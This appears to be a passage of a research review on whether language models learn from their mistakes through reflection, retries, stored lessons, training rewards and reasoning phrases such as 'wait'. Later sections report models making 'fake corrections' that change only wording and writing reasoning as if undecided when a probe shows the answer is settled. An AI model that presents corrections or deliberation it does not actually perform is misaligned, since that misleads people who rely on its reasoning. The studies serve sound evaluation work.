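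Later studies of small models conflict on whether written self-criticism helps. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared reflection with fresh attempts at programming problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reflection scored 6.1 percentage points lower and used 5.5 times as many output tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods did equally well, but reflection used 2.5 times as many tokens. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that an explicit self-critique stage improved their revisions in most settings. It attributes the improvement to useful feedback in the critique, not just added computation. That may be right, but removing the critique also removes the extra text, so it would be better to compare the critique with a sham diagnosis of the same length.

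The same question applies to work with no single right answer. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026), GPT-4o revised research ideas twice, with either feedback or a neutral request to revise. Feedback on how far an idea was from earlier work changed that distance somewhat more than the neutral request did. But no form of feedback changed the direction of the ideas more than the neutral request did, or brought them closer to the papers researchers wrote next.

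Sham diagnoses are much rarer than plain retries. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) used them during training. It made three versions of a training set of about 10,000 problems, with the same wrong answers and corrected answers but different critiques. The critiques in one version identified the actual error, those in another came from unrelated problems, and those in the third just said that the answer was wrong and asked for a correction. On the GSM8K math problems, the trained models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%. These scores can't show whether sham critiques help as much as real ones, because the model had scored 85.3% before this training, so none of the critiques had a measurable effect on GSM8K.

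### When the old attempt gets in the way

A written diagnosis usually comes with a copy of the failed attempt, and that copy can do harm. *Feedback That Backfires*, which found that small models became more likely to repeat a failed software call after seeing it fail, also separated two possible causes:

change in log-probability of repeating the call = effect of seeing the call + effect of learning that it failed

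To measure the effect of having the call in the input, the experimenter replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. The call alone accounted for 83% of the increase in repetition. The error message slightly reduced repetition in program repair and slightly increased it in tool calls.

Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call's exact wording with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase, and the models stopped reproducing the call word for word. So a diagnosis may be more useful without the attempt it describes. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement in training. The model writes a few bullet points about its attempt, then starts the task again with those points before the original instructions.

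Deleting the failed call without replacing it led to the worst repetition of any method tested. These models always chose the most likely next token, so the same input led to the same mistake. Fresh attempts can work well, but only if something varies between them, as when a model chooses its words partly at random. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be much better at using an error message. But *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found a similar tendency in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which often wrote a nearly identical program when they saw their earlier one. A written reflection only partly reduced this.

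### When the diagnosis is correct

Most of the diagnoses so far have been the model's own, and many were probably wrong. A fairer test of content is to give the model a verified diagnosis, one checked against the known cause of the error. Tyen and colleagues supplied part of one, the location of the first wrong step. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that PaLM 2 corrected on all five of their tasks.

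| | Restart from the true error | Restart from a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Knowing the error's location multiplied the repair rate by 1.7 to 3.5. In simulations, the method was worthwhile on most tasks even when the location was right only 60% to 70% of the time.

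Software deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then asked the model for that step again, up to eight times, until it wrote something different. The model never received a diagnosis in words, so it didn't have to understand a criticism or even know that it had made a mistake. Restarting from a random step often left the original error in place, so part of the advantage of restarting from the wrong step probably came from removing the error from the input.

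Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested written explanations of models' errors. Three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, had up to ten more attempts at each problem they got wrong. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanations from the correct answer, a full solution where one existed and all the solving model's earlier attempts. A filter blanked out the final answer in each explanation.

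The content of the feedback made a large difference for the Llama models, the only ones that received several kinds. On AIME 2024, which has 30 competition math problems, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with the explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, which has difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points more than under the same comparison. Both conditions allowed the same number of attempts, so extra chances can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from hints, as in Renze and Guven's experiment, because the filter hid the final answer but left the intermediate steps.

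Even so, all the models scored below what they could have reached by using all the sound feedback they received. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify Claude 3.7's remaining errors. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its classifications on 96% of a sample.

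Models sometimes failed even on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, where a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. They often kept returning to the same one or two options. Scores improved when the researchers drew 25 answers at a time and discarded any that had already failed, but still didn't reach the ceiling. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain the failures, and different models got stuck on different questions.

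The results of Tyen and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues are both consistent with correct information about a model's errors being useful but not sufficient. Tyen and colleagues found that the true location of an error helped more than a random one, although PaLM 2 still failed to repair 56% to 82% of its wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues found that models didn't fully use correct feedback, although it helped them a great deal. Much of the apparent conflict over whether models can use such information comes from this difference in what each study compared.

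How the information reached the model probably matters too. In the PaLM 2 experiment, software acted on the diagnosis and removed the error. In the later experiment, the wrong answers stayed in the conversation and the model itself had to act on the explanation. Neither study tried both methods on the same problems, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining failure comes from the wrong answers staying in view and how much from how hard the problems are.

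### Does it matter who seems to have made the mistake?

Chat systems label each piece of text in a model's input by its source, such as the user, a software tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this label affects how a model treats an error. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning and kept only tasks where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions, before asking, they added an identical copy of the claim labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

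Repeating the claim under a new label made the models much more likely to say that it was wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one label produced a significant increase, and the largest increase in each of those ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The label mattered more than the repetition. Qwen2.5-72B flagged the claim 16.7% of the time without a copy, 23.3% when the copy was also in its own reasoning, and 70.0% when the copy appeared as a memory. This suggests that a model that fails to flag an error can often still recognize it.

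Flagging an error is not the same as correcting an answer, however. Chen and colleagues scored both for Llama-3.3-70B on 30 math problems:

| Where the false claim appeared | Flagged as wrong | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user's message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a tool's output | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in the system's memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

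The model was right most often with the tool label, when it hardly ever mentioned the error, and least often with the memory label, when it nearly always mentioned it. This shows that a model can work around a false claim without mentioning it, and that it can criticize errors much more often with little change in accuracy. It doesn't show that naming an error makes the answer worse, because with only 30 problems, none of the changes in final answers was statistically significant.

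The label may affect the answer more in other conditions. In a separate test on math problems it had solved before, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a planted false claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared as its own thought, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. Telling the model to treat the system's memory as true raised the 3.3% rate to 70%. The label's effect on flagging also depends on the model. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, flagged the planted error every time, whatever the label.

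## Does a diagnosis carried into later tasks or training stop the mistake recurring?

In most of the experiments so far, the model retried the problem it had just got wrong. In everyday use, it often matters more whether the model repeats the mistake in later tasks. For example, an assistant that didn't search the test files when renaming one function should search them when it renames another the next day. Its earlier diagnosis can help it do so only through stored notes or further training.

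### How a lesson gets from one attempt to the next

Many systems that store written lessons use some version of the loop in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). A language model attempted a task, and an evaluator scored the attempt, sometimes just as a pass or a fail. After a failure, a model read the record of the attempt and wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and what to do instead. The program saved the reflection, reset the task and added the saved reflections to the model's input for the next attempt. It usually kept only the last one to three reflections, because models could not take in much text at once.

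On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, this agent solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted after each failure without reflecting. Reflections also seem to have helped on two other kinds of task, though the samples were small. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, adding a reflection to the record of the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 points. On 50 hard programming problems, the system solved 34 with reflections and 30 when it ran tests but wrote no reflections. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

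Plain retries fixed none of the wrong answers on the Wikipedia questions, whereas they fixed 19% of GPT-4's wrong answers in Renze and Guven's experiment. The Wikipedia baseline may have been unusually weak.

These agents always retried the same task, so a reflection could help just by recording a fact about it. In one example, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp, and both were on desk 1. It picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. It then reflected that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, picked up the mug first again, turned on the lamp and succeeded, so the order of the steps evidently wasn't the problem. The agent probably succeeded because it had noted the lamp's location, which would be no use in another room.

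A reflection also has to lead the agent to do something different. In *TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), 46 people and several AI systems answered 58 factual questions, most of them by searching the web, and wrote a reflection after each failure. People got 56.6% right on the first attempt, and the best AI agent got 58.6%. After a first failure, people found the right answer within five attempts 74.5% of the time, and the agent did so 50.0% of the time. People's later searches moved further from the meaning of the original question, while the models mostly reworded their searches. The models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, are small and old. No one in the study retried without reflecting, so the results don't show that reflection helped people.

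The 2023 loop is still in use. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) writes a plan after a failed action but stores only the three most recent, so each plan is lost after three more failures.

Other current agents keep larger collections and choose from them. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores useful strategies and records of mistakes. Each mistake record contains a recurring failure, its likely cause and a remedy. In a puzzle about aiming a catapult, for example, the agent kept making small adjustments in a range where they had erratic effects. The recorded cause is the assumption that results would change smoothly, and the remedy is to switch to a different search method when two similar settings produce very different results. At the start of each new episode, a retriever adds the highest-rated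 entries to the model's input.

The lessons carried over to puzzle layouts that the agent had not seen. On the two hardest levels, where models without lessons almost always failed, success rose to 83% and 96% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 100% and 76% with GPT-6 Astra. Lessons from easier puzzles also raised success on the catapult level from 11% to 44%. These results show that written lessons can help recent models a lot with new tasks. But the lessons include strategies that worked, such as a good starting height for the catapult, so diagnosing mistakes may have contributed little to the gains.

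### Measuring the diagnosis and the later behavior separately

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models that understand a mistake later avoid it. They collected 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task: text adventure games, household chores, grid navigation, science experiments, online shopping and group travel planning. Two AI models annotated the mistakes in each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the serious ones.

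The researchers then asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 whether the agent could have done better in each of these episodes, which steps went wrong, and what the mistake in those steps was. For the last question, they told the models which steps to look at. Each model answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but the right answer was always yes because every episode contained a mistake. Each got all three questions right on fewer than 30% of episodes.

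Huang and colleagues measured behavior with a separate set of 3,564 test cases. An agent first went through a recorded episode containing a certain kind of mistake, sometimes followed by other episodes without it. They then put the agent into an episode cut off just before the same kind of mistake. This gave every agent the opportunity to repeat it, which an ordinary new task might not. For single-step errors, an agent counted as avoiding the mistake if none of its later actions produced the same response from the environment as the original mistake, even if it went wrong in some other way.

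Agents avoided single-step errors 48.5% of the time when the model had answered all three questions about the earlier episode correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Detecting that something was wrong predicted nothing, though there were very few failures of detection to compare. Finding the right steps went with slightly worse avoidance, at 34.6% compared with 39.6%. The 34.6% includes the fully correct diagnoses, and taking them out makes the contrast much larger:

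| The model's answers about the earlier episode | Mistake later avoided |
|---|---|
| Right steps, right explanation | 48.5% |
| Right steps, wrong explanation | about 21% (calculated) |
| Wrong steps, or no mistake detected | 39.6% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows where a mistake happened but not why has nothing to act on and may be misled. That is possible, but the figures combine six tasks with very different avoidance rates. With Qwen3-32B, agents avoided 14% to 29% of mistakes in household chores and 51% to 65% in science experiments, depending on the type of memory. If models find it easier to explain mistakes in the tasks where mistakes are easier to avoid, good diagnoses will correlate with avoidance even if they don't cause it.

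The diagnoses were also answers to exam questions, not the notes the agents had stored, so they show whether a model could diagnose an episode but not what it carried into the next one. Even after a fully correct diagnosis, agents repeated the mistake slightly more than half the time.

Comparing agents with and without a memory is a better test of whether stored lessons have an effect. This table shows the percentage of the time that Qwen3-32B avoided the old mistake. EvoTest is a method that stores past experience and also rewrites the agent's instructions.

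| | Text games | Chores | Grid navigation | Science | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| Old episodes, retrieved as they were | 29.0 | 14.0 | 40.5 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 37.1 |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 31.9 | 16.1 | 24.5 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 35.9 |
| EvoTest | 38.1 | 21.3 | 27.6 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 37.1 |

Reflexion's written lessons improved avoidance by an average of only 1.3 points across the six tasks. Retrieving the old episodes without any lesson improved it by 4.4 points, mostly because of grid navigation. EvoTest did better than no memory on every task, by 5.9 points on average. Its advantage over Reflexion suggests that how the software uses past experience matters, but the two methods differ in too many ways to say which difference helped.

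The model that explained mistakes better did not avoid more of them either. GPT-4.1's explanations scored 0.75 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.60 for Qwen3-32B. But with Reflexion, GPT-4.1 avoided 30.0% of mistakes in text games and 16.5% in household chores, almost the same as Qwen3-32B. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so agents in use today probably avoid a larger share of mistakes.

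### Lessons that fade, misfire or are wrong

Huang and colleagues also varied how many other episodes came between the lesson and the test. The next table shows avoidance in the text games when the test came from the same episode as the lesson. ReMem is a method that selects and condenses memories.

| | Tested immediately | After nine other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.3% | 8.3% |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 26.7% | 16.7% |
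| EvoTest | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons, but their results are weak evidence of forgetting in general. EvoTest's drop looks like forgetting, and they attribute it to unrelated episodes crowding the memory and making the right lesson harder to retrieve. The agent without a memory had nothing to forget, yet its rate also fell by 15 points, so the later test cases must have been harder or just different. Reflexion's small lead over that agent grew. The percentages in the second column look like fractions of 11 or 12, so each may come from only about a dozen cases. The results do suggest that a well-managed memory can keep a lesson available.

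Lessons could also hurt performance when the task changed. In the text games, Huang and colleagues gave agents a lesson from one game and tested them on another. All six methods with a memory made less progress than the agent without one, which completed 23.9% of the game on average. A method called AutoSkill avoided the old mistake most often (46.2%) but made the least progress (17.6%), so an agent can evidently stop making a particular mistake and still get worse at the task. The gap in progress mostly closed after the agents had seen more episodes.

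Overly specific notes probably explain some of this. In a detective game, one agent wrote that it should always go north from the chief's office and that the restaurant was a trap, which would be useless or misleading in other games. Another note on the same game was to read any documents the agent picked up and to stop repeating actions that achieved nothing, which could help in many games. Similarly, for the assistant that renames functions, "search the whole project before renaming anything" applies much more widely than "search the tests folder", which works only in projects that have a folder of that name.

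A stored lesson can also be wrong. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, made Qwen3-8B assign each failure to one of five categories before writing a rule for the next attempt. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, the model attributed the failure to the answer's formatting. In 58 cases it then repeated the same formatting error on every remaining attempt. In another case it attributed the failure to formatting twice before it identified that it had been reading the wrong passage and answered correctly.

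The model solved 38% of the questions with the forced categories and 50% with free reflection. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Zhou chose 55 of the 100 questions from those already solved with free reflection. Some formatting complaints may also have been justified, since the system sometimes rejected answers over small differences in wording. Still, the model's diagnoses looked specific but helped it very little.

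### Paying the reward to the reflection

Stored notes don't change the model itself. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models to write more useful reflections. When a model failed a problem, it wrote a reflection and tried again with the reflection in its input. If the second attempt succeeded, the training rewarded the words of the reflection but not those of the answer. This method requires a program that can check answers, but no examples of good reflections.

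The training method, GRPO, compares several texts that a model writes in response to the same prompt. Let r_i be 1 if the retry after reflection i succeeds and 0 if it fails. In a simple form, the advantage of that reflection over the others in a group of G is:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Suppose the model writes eight reflections on one failure, and two of them lead to a right answer on the retry. The average reward is 0.25, so the advantage is +0.75 for those two and −0.25 for the other six. Training makes the words of the two successful reflections more likely and the words of the others less likely. If all eight retries succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

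Bensal and colleagues tested this on calls to software tools and on number puzzles, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for four of their ten results. The second-try columns include problems the model solved on the first try.

| | First try, before training | Second try, before training | First try, after training | Second try, after training |
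|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Tool calls, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

The models repaired a larger share of their failures after training in all ten cases. For Qwen2-7B, the share rose from 9% to 18% (calculated from the table). Before training, the reflections had helped little. Similarly, *R³L* (2026), which also trains models to reflect and retry, found that in most of its setups retries at first scored hardly any better than first attempts.

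The gains on the first try are more surprising, because the model has not yet written a reflection. The models seem more likely to have improved at the tasks they practiced than at reasoning in general. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practicing reflection improved general reasoning, but they found that the trained models' scores on four general tests, two of them in math, hardly changed.

That could happen even though only the reflection was rewarded, because the same weights produce the reflection and the answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reflection is a diagnosis. If a model works out the right equation while supposedly explaining its mistake, the retry will succeed and training will reinforce that calculation. A plain retry would also succeed more often once the model was better at the puzzles. The researchers didn't train another model on the same failed problems without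 reflection, which they would have needed to do to separate these effects.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) comes closer to rewarding lessons that prevent later mistakes. A model reads an agent's attempts at a batch of tasks and writes new general instructions to help the agent with future tasks. But the model's reward is the agent's average score on a repeat of the same batch with those instructions. Instructions containing the solutions to those tasks would therefore earn a high reward but be useless later, so only a test on new tasks can show whether the lesson was general.

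### Better diagnosis or more practice?

In *ScRPO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used math problems to make the comparison with plain practice that Bensal and colleagues had left out. Their method alternates between two kinds of training. In the first, the model practices in the ordinary way, with rewards for right answers, and the program saves the model's wrong answers to problems of medium difficulty, which the model solves between a third and two-thirds of the time. In the second, which takes place every fifth round, the model sees some of these wrong answers, writes an analysis of each and attempts a corrected solution. If the solution is right, only the analysis earns the reward.

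The table gives average accuracy on five math tests for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary practice (GRPO) | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward | 61.6% | 75.6% |
| ScRPO | 64.8% | 77.8% |
| ScRPO without selecting medium-difficulty problems | 63.7% | 76.6% |
| ScRPO with the reward on all the words | 63.4% | 76.1% |

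Ordinary training, which rewards right answers, scored less than a point higher than Reflect, Retry, Reward, which rewards the reflection. Li and colleagues ran Reflect, Retry, Reward themselves, on tasks it was not designed for, but the result suggests that rewarding the reflection has no special advantage.

ScRPO beat ordinary practice by 2.3 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. Without the selection of medium-difficulty problems, its lead shrank to 1.2 and 0.2 points. So the choice of practice problems accounts for about half of the lead for the smaller model and most of it for the larger one.

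The last row is better evidence that the analysis itself helps. Rewarding the corrected solution as well as the analysis lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 1.7 points, so where the reward goes does seem to matter. But an analysis of a math error often contains much of the right solution. In their main comparisons, Li and colleagues did not test retrying the saved problems without an analysis, which would have shown whether writing one was necessary.

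A model can also learn to recover from mistakes without writing a diagnosis. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took failed attempts at math problems, cut each attempt off halfway and had the model continue it five times. They trained the model to produce the continuations that reached the right answer, but not to reproduce the first half of the failed attempt. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on an equal number of solutions that were right from the start.

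Training on recoveries gave better results than training on ordinary solutions on all seven tests of math, science and programming, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but most of the differences were small. On the Minerva math test, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 37.6% to 46.7% with ordinary solutions and to 47.8% with recoveries, so nearly all of the gain did not require failed attempts in the training data. The model trained on recoveries also wrote "I was wrong" more often, 88 times compared with 60 on one set of competition problems, although it had not been trained on labeled diagnoses.

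The lead was much larger with 10,000 training examples, but only when the researchers included a second round of data. The second round came from cases where the model's first attempt at recovery had also failed and it had to try again. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two sets of competition math problems.

| 10,000 training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
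| Solutions that were right from the start | 52.2% | 30.0% |
| Recoveries, first round only | 52.9% | 33.3% |
| Recoveries, both rounds | 60.0% | 43.3% |

Chen and colleagues credit the method's success to the model learning how to recover from errors, but practice on harder problems could also explain it. A problem enters the recovery data only if the model has failed it at least once, and enters the second round only if the model has failed it again. The ordinary solutions can include easy problems that the model always gets right. The researchers report matching the number of examples in the two sets, but they don't report matching the difficulty of the problems. Training a model on ordinary solutions to the same hard problems would show how much the failed beginnings add.

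## Does reflective language during reasoning mark a real correction?

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models largely by rewarding right answers, and the reasoning often contains phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" or "let me check this again." Each phrase is a brief self-diagnosis that the model can still act on. Researchers can check whether the model then drops the faulty step and ends with the right answer.

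### A million answers, with and without a change of course

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained three small models to reason and saved copies of them along the way. They collected more than a million answers to math problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. They counted a shift when a model abandoned one strategy partway through and took up a different one. Software first looked for cue words such as "wait" or "actually," and GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had really changed. On the math problems, its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators.

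Shifts occurred in 6.31% of the answers. Answers with a shift were right 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the rest. But about 70% of the shifts (calculated from the paper's counts) came from the Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. Excluding those puzzles, answers with a shift were right about 22% of the time, compared with about 40% for the rest.

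| | Answers with a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Math, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| Crosswords, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The crossword result is the opposite, but another table in the same paper shows crossword answers with a shift scoring 6 points lower, so the crossword evidence is unclear.

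Hard problems explain part of the gap in math. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared answers to the same problem, the smallest model's gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The rest may arise because a model changes strategy when an attempt is already going badly. A shift is therefore a reason to distrust an answer. These figures don't show that shifting made the answer worse, although the paper sometimes calls shifts harmful.

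The researchers also set a stricter test for a moment of insight. Earlier copies of the model had to fail the problem almost every time and rarely shift while attempting it. In the current copy, answers with a shift had to be right more often than its answers overall:

P(right | shift) − P(right) > δ

Here δ is the smallest gain that counts. Only 1.79% of samples passed, though a test with three conditions will exclude a lot.

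In the smallest model's math answers, shifts went with lower accuracy even when the model was uncertain, though the gap was smaller than when it was more confident. To measure uncertainty, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used the entropy of the model's probabilities for each next token, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. In the most uncertain fifth of answers, those with a shift were right 7.4 points less often than the others. In the remaining four-fifths, the gap was 22.9 points.

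### Which habits go with right answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at smaller corrections as well. They had GPT-4o label nine habits in 15,282 responses from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three tests with text alone and three with images. For each habit they calculated a "lift":

lift = P(right | habit present) − P(right | habit absent)

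The table shows how often four of the habits appeared in reasoning models and in comparison models without reasoning training, along with the increase in percentage points.

| | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift, text | Lift, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
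| Confidence that fits the reasoning | similar | similar | +79.6 | +72.2 |

Reasoning training greatly increased the first three habits, which make a response look reflective, but barely changed the fourth. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training mostly increases habits that don't predict success, and recommend rewarding well-judged confidence instead.

However, the lift for confidence is suspiciously large. GPT-4o had the correct answer while labeling, and a judge with that information will probably rate the reasoning behind a right answer as strong and the confidence as justified. The confidence label may therefore partly restate whether the answer was right. The same problem could affect the other labels, but probably less, because it is easier to see whether a model expressed doubt or revised a step.

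Self-correction was more closely associated with right answers than the paper's main conclusion suggests. To control for difficulty, the researchers had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 math problems eight times. On the same problem, the reasoning version was right about 27 percentage points more often when it corrected itself than when it didn't, and the ordinary version about 8 points more often. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference to the reasoning version's accuracy. Among responses in which GPT-4o had found at least one fault, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often.

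These results seem to contradict those of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, probably because the two studies counted different things. A model that revises a single step has often found a slip and repaired it, whereas a model that abandons a whole strategy is often stuck. The models also differed, since d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained theirs only briefly.

The advantage may shrink as models grow. On math problems with images, the lift for self-correction was 30.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 5.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter model, which still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses. Perhaps the larger model had fewer errors to correct.

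### Corrections that change only the wording

A model can also announce a correction, edit the text and continue with the same faulty logic. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this a fake correction in *FoE*, a study of how errors spread through reasoning. They told Qwen3-8B that its early reasoning contained an error and sorted its reactions into three types. Reasoning models often write several solutions to a problem before answering, so the researchers compared the first solution with the later ones.

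| | True correction | Fake correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | about 5% (calculated) | 64.2% | 31.1% |

Even in the first solution, with outside help, about a third of the corrections changed nothing that mattered. The drop in later solutions may have more to do with distance from the error than with starting a new solution. By then the model had written a lot of text that relied on the error and would have had to revise all of it.

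Later solutions rarely corrected a wrong first one. On a set of competition math problems, excluding cases where the first and later solutions were both right, Qwen3-8B went from a wrong answer to a right one in 5.4% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.5%.

### Looking inside the model

Text alone can't show whether a model computed anything different when it wrote "wait." Researchers investigate this mainly by using probes and steering on the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

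A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. To build one, researchers collect activations from many examples with known labels, such as true and false answers. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

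Steering tests whether it does. In the simplest method, researchers average the activations for each group of examples and subtract one average from the other. They then add some multiple α of that difference, v, to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

If the model's behavior changes in the expected way, the direction v affects that behavior and doesn't just accompany it.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) used both tools to study why models seldom take back wrong answers. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept only the wrong answers that the model could recognize as wrong, such as Hillary Clinton, whose birthplace it stated correctly when asked separately. Then they let each model continue writing after its answer. The models took back at most 26% of these wrong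 answers, and one model took back only 1.5% on one set of questions. When a model did take back an answer, it was usually right to do so.

When a model doesn't retract a wrong answer that it can contradict in another conversation, the evidence suggests that it treats the answer as right at that moment, rather than internally registering the error and not writing it. Yang and Jia trained a probe on true and false answers to unrelated trivia and science questions, and called its score the model's belief. The score predicted poorly whether the model's own answers were correct, but it predicted much better whether the model would retract them.

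Steering gave the same result. When the researchers pushed the activations toward "false" at the last token of the answer, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers. When they pushed toward "true," the models retracted almost none. Steering worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing after its answer. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after its answer 74% of the time without steering, 0.2% when steered toward "false," and 99% when steered toward "true."

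A model can retract an answer without correcting it, and the steered models also retracted answers that were right. In a test on school math, Yang and Jia steered Llama toward "false" at the exact point of a mistake, and it reached the right answer in 20% of those cases. They left out reasoning models, which often retract statements, so their results better explain why models stay silent about errors than why reasoning models write "wait" so frequently.

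### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

A reasoning model may write as if it were still deciding when its answer is already settled. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this performative reasoning in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the activations partway through the reasoning, and compared these predictions with those of another model that could read only the text.

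On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. From the start, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and the probe's predictions improved at about the same pace, which suggests that the model was working out its answer as it wrote. Goodfire, the AI research company where most of the researchers work, says it doesn't use "performative" to mean deceptive.

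Phrases such as "wait" looked more genuine than the rest of the reasoning. On the easier questions, Boppana and colleagues counted the steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization. Such steps made up 2.0% of the total when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. In a question about Python, for example, the model wrote that the syntax had changed between versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

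This is evidence that such phrases reflect uncertainty, but the paper overstates it. Its abstract says that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, yet they also appeared about once every 50 steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout. Nor did they reliably coincide with changes in the prediction. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow such changes on the easy questions but not on the hard ones, while in GPT-OSS the phrases tended to precede them. A model can also be uncertain without correcting anything.

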